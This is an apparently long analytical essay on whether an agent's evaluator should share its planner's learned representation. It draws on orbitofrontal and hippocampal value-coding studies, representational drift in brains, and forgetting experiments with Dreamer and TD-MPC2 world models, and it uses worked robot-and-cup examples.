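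This is good evidence that the neurons are shared but don't use a single undivided code. However, it covers only offers, choices and expected rewards, not predictions of events that have no value. It also doesn't show that any other brain area actually applies these weights.

*Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* (Elston and Wallis, 2025) addresses the question more directly by making value depend on a task state. On each trial, a monkey saw a cue for state A or state B, and then usually chose between two pictures. In state A, for example, a lollipop earned four drops of juice and a postbox earned one. In state B, the rewards were reversed. The state changed unpredictably, so the two monkeys in the study couldn't rely on the previous trial's rewards. They still chose the better picture in 93% to 98% of trials.

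Elston and Wallis recorded from the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex at the same time. When the cue appeared, neurons in the hippocampus represented the state, but the number of orbitofrontal neurons that did so was barely above chance. The pattern reversed when the pictures appeared and the monkey had to choose. Many orbitofrontal neurons then represented value in only one of the two states.

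The researchers also compared the direction in which each region's population activity changed as value increased. Between states A and B, this direction turned by an average of 34° in the hippocampus and 77° in the orbitofrontal cortex. If a fixed weighted sum of the activity reads value perfectly in state A, the fraction of the signal it picks up in state B is the cosine of that angle, or about 83% in the hippocampus and 22% in the orbitofrontal cortex. The order and spacing of the values stayed much the same, as the cup's coordinates did when the planner's code made a quarter turn. A system that reads value from the orbitofrontal cortex would need to know the state or use different weights in each one.

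The contrast between the regions is less clear in another test. In both regions, a classifier trained on the values in one state was considerably less accurate when applied to the other, so the hippocampus doesn't seem to have a fully general value code either.

Elston and Wallis propose that the hippocampus sends the state to the orbitofrontal cortex, which then selects the right set of value neurons. After the cue, electrical rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second became more closely synchronised between the two regions, and statistical tests suggested that the influence ran mainly from the hippocampus to the orbitofrontal cortex. Orbitofrontal neurons that would later represent the state were already firing in time with this rhythm, although their firing rates didn't yet differ. This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't interrupt the rhythm or silence the hippocampus,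 and they acknowledge that a third area might coordinate both regions.

If the proposal is right, valuation uses a representation of the state but isn't part of that representation. Elston and Wallis see this as an advantage because an animal whose goals change can revise its values and keep its knowledge of how the world works.

### Values for learning and values for choice

A brain region can also represent value without using it to choose. Miller and colleagues used a two-step task to separate these roles in rats. A rat first chose one of two ports. Each choice led to one of two outcome ports 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. One outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally reversed.

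The rats had to learn the value V of each outcome port o, but they could calculate the value Q of each choice c from the structure of the task:

Q(c) = Σ P(o | c) · V(o)

If V is 0.8 for the left outcome port and 0.2 for the right, the choice that leads left 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other choice is worth 0.32. The probabilities P(o | c) are a small world model, and the rats' behaviour showed that they planned with it.

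Miller and colleagues recorded 477 orbitofrontal units, again a mixture of single neurons and small groups. At the outcome port, 36% of them represented the value of that port. At most 7% represented the difference in value between the two choices. They then used light to briefly silence the region in nine rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made later choices depend less on the results of earlier trials, but silencing it between the end of the reward and the next choice had no significant effect.

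Silencing reduced the influence of the two preceding trials but not that of the trial on which it happened. This is the pattern expected if silencing weakens the old value's contribution to learning. Suppose the rat updates a port's value by adding 0.6 times the old value to 0.4 times the new reward. The previous reward then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the new estimate. If silencing halves the old value's contribution, that weight falls to 0.12, but the newest reward keeps its weight of 0.4. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain and doesn't drive choice directly.

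In other experiments, however, researchers disrupted orbitofrontal activity in mice and monkeys that were choosing between amounts of differently flavoured drinks, and the animals' choices changed on those trials. Miller and colleagues consider whether flavour explains the conflicting results, but silencing the region in rats didn't affect choice even in a task with flavours. The species may differ, or the region may help to update an animal's plans whenever a task requires it, which could be after the outcome in one task and just before the choice in another.

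The only reward in Miller's task was a drop of water of fixed size, so neurons that seemed to represent the value of a port might instead have represented the probability that water would appear there, which is a prediction about an event. Miller and colleagues accept that their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Any study with a single kind of reward has this problem, because the predicted event and its value always change together.

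### Common code or neighbouring codes

Changing the flavour of a reward is one way to separate prediction from value. Dopamine neurons in healthy rats fire more when a reward unexpectedly has a different flavour, even if the rats value both flavours equally. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, this response disappeared after damage to either the orbitofrontal cortex or the hippocampus. In the earlier experiments, damage to the same regions disrupted prediction errors about the amount and timing of reward. These regions are therefore needed to predict both what will come and how good it will be.

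This is the strongest causal evidence for a common basis. It supports shared regions but doesn't establish a shared code, because a lesion destroys all the neurons in an area. It would therefore disrupt both kinds of prediction even if each had its own neurons or its own pattern within the same neurons. The silencing experiments have the same limit. The recordings can distinguish patterns, but they are correlational. Those of Kimmel and colleagues and of Elston and Wallis suggest that value has its own patterns, which in Elston and Wallis's recordings depend on the task state.

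A decisive experiment would change only the part of a region's activity that represents a hidden state, without disrupting the rest. If the brain computes value from that representation, the animal should immediately expect different events and value its options differently, without new learning. If the brain computes value from a separate representation, the animal's expectations should change while its values stay the same, at least at first. None of the experiments described here made such a selective change. They support the claim that valuation depends on information about the state, but they don't show whether it uses the same representation as prediction.

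The rat lesions and the human scans may not concern the same brain area, so combining them is also risky. Rao, Six and colleagues (2025), in *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making*, explain that rats lack a clear counterpart to much of the human orbitofrontal cortex. Even the match between monkeys and people is uncertain, since value signals appear in the central part of the region in monkeys but in the medial part in people, where Schuck and colleagues found all three hidden facts. Rao and colleagues regard reconciling the coding of task states with values that depend on those states as an open problem.

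## Should the evaluator share the planner's representation?

Engineers can choose among three designs. In a fully shared design, the evaluator reads the planner's latent states and gets no correction after its training ends. In a separate design, the evaluator has its own encoder and states, and the map τ translates the planner's states into the evaluator's. In a corrected design, the evaluator also reads the planner's latent states, but it continues to be corrected by signals that bypass the planner's encoder, such as measured rewards, readings from another sensor or labels from people. Dreamer and TD-MPC2 have a corrected design while they collect real rewards and a fully shared one afterwards.

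| | Fully shared code | Separate codes with a translator | Shared code with outside correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can distinguish | Only what the planner's code keeps | The same for imagined states, but its own sensors can show more about the present | Only what the planner's code keeps, though persistent errors can reveal that something is missing |
| How errors correlate | A fault in the encoder misleads both parts | Less, if the sensors and training data differ, but the translator adds errors of its own | Strongly, until a correction arrives |
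| What happens when the world model changes | The evaluator can become wrong | The goal stays valid, but the translator can become wrong | The evaluator can catch up wherever signals arrive |

### A distinction that the code has lost

Suppose a whole cup in the sink is worth +1 and a cracked one −1, and the planner's encoder gives both the same latent state z. An evaluator that reads only z computes some function g(z), so it must give both cups the same score. If the two kinds of cup are equally common, a score of g has an average squared error of

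½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1

The error is smallest at g = 0, where it is still 1. The best evaluator therefore scores both cups 0, and neither a larger network nor more examples can improve on that. Random scores wouldn't help either, because they would have the same distribution for both cups.

If nine cups in ten are whole, the best score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for every cup. This score is correct on average only while that proportion holds, and a planner can change the proportion. Suppose a hard push gets the cup into the sink quickly but cracks it half the time. The push is worth 0 on average but still scores 0.8, so the planner prefers it to leaving the cup on the counter, which the evaluator correctly scores at 0.5.

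A separate encoder can keep the distinction if its own observations contain it, for example if they come from a side camera that shows the crack. If, like the planner's encoder, it receives only the overhead image, which doesn't show the crack, then its input is the same for both cups and the proof applies to it as well.

Imagined states are harder to judge because there are no camera images of them. The evaluator could apply its own encoder to an image decoded from the planner's latent state z, but that image depends only on z, so it is the same for both cups. A translated state τ(z) has the same limitation. To distinguish two imagined outcomes that the planner represents with the same z, the evaluator needs its own predictor to estimate the plan's effects from its own observation. In this example the predictor could be very simple, since a cup that is cracked now will still be cracked in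 the sink. Predicting which pushes will crack an intact cup would take a much better predictor, so full separation can mean building a second world model.

Outside signals can't restore the missing distinction to the evaluator's input, but they can show that it is missing. If cracked and intact cups are equally common, the measured values will keep differing from the evaluator's score by 1 however long it trains. Ordinary noise could produce the same pattern, so engineers would still have to look for the cause. If gradients from the error also update the encoder, and the planner's camera can see the crack, the encoder may learn to include it in the code.

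### Errors that two judges share

An engineer may add a second evaluator to catch plans that the first wrongly approves. Suppose each evaluator wrongly approves a fraction p of bad plans, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The fraction that both approve is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each evaluator approves a bad plan with probability p = 0.1, both approve 1% of bad plans when their mistakes are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always make the same mistakes. A shared encoder sets a minimum for this figure. If it gives a bad outcome the same representation as a good one in 8% of bad plans, and both evaluators approve that representation, they will both approve at least 8% of bad plans. Adding a third evaluator that uses the same encoding wouldn't lower this minimum.

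Giving the evaluator its own encoder doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the planner's. Both encoders may be trained on the same recordings, in which cracked cups are rare, and both may take input from the same camera. There is also evidence that separately trained networks agree on coarse similarities. This agreement makes it easier to translate between their representations, but it is also a reason to expect some of their mistakes to coincide. Using a different sensor probably makes the errors more independent than using a different random seed does. Engineers should measure the correlation between the errors on plans that the search has produced, since search favours plans that every evaluator in its objective scores too highly.

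Even an accurate separate evaluator will reject good plans if the translator is faulty. It may also be too slow for a search that scores thousands of imagined sequences per decision. A reasonable compromise is to guide the search with an evaluator that shares the planner's representation, and use the separate one only to check the few plans that remain. The separate evaluator can also check each new observation after the robot acts. This can catch a cup drifting towards the edge of the counter before it falls, but it comes too late if the last push broke the cup.

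### When the world model keeps learning

An evaluator can also become wrong without any change in the goal. In the first section, the planner stored a cup's position (x, y) as (−y, x), and the evaluator learned to read x from the second number. Suppose the world model keeps learning and its code slowly turns by an angle θ. Prediction doesn't suffer, because the predictor turns with the code, but the second number is now

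x cos θ − y sin θ

At θ = 0, the cup at (3, 1) scores 3 and the cup at (1, −4) scores 1. The ranking reverses once the code has turned by about 22°. At 30° the scores are 2.1 and 2.9, and the planner again prefers the cup near the front edge.

Real agents have shown something similar. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on small grid worlds, one task after another. In a two-task test, Nijjer froze the actor once it had mastered the first task and kept training the world model. The actor's score on the first task fell from near 1 to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 in the three runs. The actor reads the world model's latent states, as an evaluator sharing the planner's representation would, and those states had changed.

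That test used no replay, so the world model stopped training on recordings of the first task. With replay, across four tasks, the reward head kept what it had learned. Nijjer measured how much more reward it predicted at successful moments than at unrewarded ones. On the task that the agents always forgot, the final difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its original size. Because only one of the tests used replay, the two results don't compare a frozen reader with a learning one under equal conditions. A further probe found that the code drifted under replay too. By the end, the margin by which the old actions were preferred was −0.25 on the forgotten task, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 on two more stable ones.

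The reward head had kept up with the changing code because it went on learning from old recordings. The actor had also gone on learning, but it lost the skill anyway. Nijjer then froze the world model and had the actor imitate the quarter of its imagined attempts that the reward and value heads scored highest. This restored the skill in all three runs without any new experience, whereas Dreamer's usual training in imagination restored it in none. So the old goal was still readable from the code, at least in these small worlds and with three runs per experiment.

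Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested frozen readers on a larger scale in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*. A simulated robot arm learned six sequences of tasks, such as picking up a cube, opening a drawer, and then putting the cube in the drawer. Each task had its own reward, value and action heads. The researchers froze these heads when the next task began, while the encoder and predictor kept learning. The table shows how many points scores on earlier tasks fell, on a scale where 100 is the score of a hand-written expert program. Each figure averages four training methods, three of which try to prevent forgetting.

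| What the final task recombined | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| Objects and scenes | 11.8 | 57.8 |
| Both | 30.1 | 68.7 |

Changes in what the robot saw hurt performance more than changes in what it did. Zhou and colleagues explain that new scenes alter the encoder, which changes the states that every other component receives. But a frozen head can fail because the encoder now represents the same information differently, because the encoder no longer keeps some of that information, or because the predictor has become worse at the old task. The losses in the table combine all three effects.

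A second experiment partly separates the effects of a changing encoder from those of a changing predictor. The researchers pretrained an encoder on demonstrations of every task, including future ones, and froze it. TD-MPC2 still lost 35 points on average, so a stable encoder wasn't enough while the predictor kept changing. A modular model that added new prediction modules for each task and froze the old ones lost only 3.9 points, though the added modules also gave it more capacity. Without the pretrained encoder, the modular model did no better than TD-MPC2.

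Predictors can also forget earlier tasks when nothing is wrong with the evaluator. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) kept separate recordings of each task and measured prediction error on all of them as agents learned new tasks. Errors on earlier tasks rose in every comparison agent except one with a perfect memory. The paper's own model, designed to learn continuously, stayed nearly as accurate throughout, but it handles only moderately long lists of measurements, not images.

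The simplest way to keep updates to the world model from making the evaluator inaccurate is to freeze the whole model, but then it can't learn. Otherwise, engineers can store observations with known scores, encode them again after each update and refit the evaluator on them. They would also need to check the evaluator again on imagined states, since an update can change the predictor's errors as well as the encoding.

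### Drifting codes in the brain

Brains have a similar problem, called representational drift. The neural activity that accompanies a familiar task changes over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded this drift in mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. Within two weeks, 60% of the parietal neurons that fired strongly at particular places had changed where they fired most.

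Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used these recordings to study how a mouse's position could still be decoded as the neurons' activity drifted. A weighted sum of the activity gave the position to within about 47 cm on average, compared with about 150 cm by chance. Weights fitted on one day worked worse the further away the test day was. A single set of weights fitted to many days did better than it would have if the drift were random, but somewhat worse than weights fitted afresh each day. Changing the weights by about 12% to 25% per session closed most of this gap, and the researchers consider that amount of change realistic for connections between neurons.

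They also showed that a simple rule could make these changes if each connection had access to the recent error in the decoded position. That error signal is a correction from outside, and the rate of correction matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner's code turns by 2° a day and the evaluator removes a fraction k of its accumulated mismatch each day. The mismatch settles at 2/k degrees, where the daily correction equals the daily turn. If k is 0.2, the mismatch is 10° and the ranking of the two cups stays the same. If labels are scarcer and k is 0.05, it is 40° and the ranking reverses.

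Some proposed mechanisms need no outside signal. *Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) models how a stable group of neurons could track a changing one. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) presents an idealised reader for simulated neurons that each respond most to one direction. Neurons with similar preferred directions tend to fire together, so a change in which neurons fire together reveals that some preferred directions have moved. But these correlations stay the same if every preferred direction turns by the same angle, just as turning the cup's code leaves all distances unchanged, so the reader also needs its estimates from the day before to determine the overall direction. It stayed accurate long after a fixed reader's accuracy had fallen to chance, but small errors accumulated and eventually made it less accurate.

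The simulated reader worked better when a few neurons changed a lot than when all of them changed a little, because a large change is easier to distinguish from noise. In the mouse recordings, Micou and O'Leary attributed about 74% of the changes in parietal cortex and 58% of those in visual cortex to sudden jumps. They call the comparison preliminary because it covers two regions under different conditions and the estimates overlap. They also leave open whether the brain has such a reader.

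Tracking drift from neural activity alone is risky because the activity doesn't always show whether the code or the world has changed. This risk matters more for an evaluator than for a position decoder, since an evaluator that adjusts to every shift might treat a real deterioration as drift and keep scoring it as good.

The evaluator could also read relations between states instead of absolute patterns. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, found that responses to photographs changed over many months, while the differences between the responses to different photographs did not. A planner that scores states by their distance from a goal picture could use this kind of stability if it encodes the picture again after each update. If it kept the goal's old latent state instead, a rotation of the representation would move every new state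 relative to the goal.

Value codes may be among the more stable neural codes. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* (Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues, 2023), mice learned that some odours always led to a reward, some did half the time and others never did. The researchers followed 371 prefrontal neurons in eight mice over three training sessions. Models fitted to the neurons' activity in the third session predicted their activity in the first two better than chance, though less well than in the third. Three sessions is a short time compared with the weeks over which parietal codes change, so this doesn't establish that value codes are permanently stable.

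Stability also depends on what the neurons encode. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that some neurons' responses to one kind of stimulus stayed stable while their responses to natural scenes changed. If artificial representations behave similarly, an evaluator could pass a check on simple test pictures and still be wrong about a cluttered kitchen. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* traces part of the measured drift to changes in how animals sample what is in front of them, so some of it may not be a change in the neural code.

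### Do reward gradients improve the code or narrow it?

If reward errors send gradients into the encoder, it is more likely to keep information that the current goal depends on, but it can also lose information that the next goal will need. For example, suppose an encoder has room for only one fact about a scene. Leaving out the lighting adds 10 units of picture error, while leaving out a crack adds only 0.1. The reward depends on the crack, so leaving it out also adds β units of reward error, where β is the weight that training gives to reward. The total error is therefore 0.1 + β if the encoder keeps the lighting and 10 if it keeps the crack. If β is below 9.9, the encoder keeps the lighting and the evaluator can't detect cracks. If β is above 9.9, the encoder keeps the crack, and a later goal that depends on the lighting will fail. An encoder with room for both facts would not have to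 drop either.

The most direct evidence is an ablation in the 2020 version of Dreamer. Blocking the reward gradient did not hurt overall performance on Atari games, while blocking the image gradient hurt it a great deal. Each agent was tested on the task it was trained for, where reward gradients should help most, so the result counts against the view that they are necessary. But the experiment didn't measure how much reward gradients make the representation less useful for other goals.

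The forgetting figures for the robot arm look like evidence of narrowing. Zhou and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's advantage to its decoder, because reconstructing the picture encourages the code to keep details that the current task doesn't use. TD-MPC2's objective doesn't require that. The explanation is plausible, but DreamerV3's encoder normally receives reward gradients too, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of having a decoder. The two agents also differ in their memory and in how they choose actions.

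TD-MPC2 learned the final tasks faster with the frozen encoder than from scratch, even though the encoder had been trained only to reconstruct its input, without any reward. The average forward-transfer score was 38, where any score above 0 means faster learning. Reward gradients into the encoder were therefore unnecessary for these tasks, although few engineers would have demonstrations of every future task in advance.

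A clean test would be to train one agent twice on the same data, with and without reward gradients into the encoder, and then fit new evaluators for goals that neither version was trained on. Until someone runs this test, including a decoder or another broad prediction objective seems a sensible precaution for any world model used for more than one goal.

### From brains to modular agents

The orbitofrontal experiments are reasonable evidence that an effective agent doesn't need two completely separate models of the world, but not that the brain's planner and evaluator use the same representation.

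The brain's arrangement doesn't show that sharing is the better design, because it may be a good solution to constraints that artificial agents don't have. Brains evolved with slow neurons, a limited energy supply and a genome that can't specify learned concepts. An engineer can copy a network exactly, freeze it, or give the evaluator its own camera.

Brains also receive correction throughout life. If Byrnes is right that innate circuits keep checking learned forecasts against the body, the closest artificial counterpart is the corrected design, not the fully shared one. The brain is not a precedent for training a reward model on a planner's latent states and then freezing it while the planner keeps learning.

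Multiple value signals don't necessarily provide independent checks. Ottenheimer and colleagues recorded from 11 brain regions and found neurons in all of them that tracked an odour's value. They could decode value with similar accuracy from each cortical region. They suggest that this wide distribution would make value signals hard to abolish by disturbing one region. It would protect much less against a mistake that all the regions inherit, such as a misidentified odour. The researchers also caution that some of these signals may reflect motivation or arousal instead of value.

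The modular robot model was modular in that it divided its predictions among several networks, but its reward and value heads still read the same latent states as its planner. Its low forgetting is therefore evidence for protecting old predictors, but little evidence for or against keeping the evaluator separate.

Laboratory animals also use their evaluators to compare far fewer options than artificial planners do. A rat choosing between two wells, or a monkey choosing between two pictures, has few chances to find an option that its brain overvalues. A shared code that is reliable enough for the animal could still fail when a planner searches through thousands of imagined sequences.
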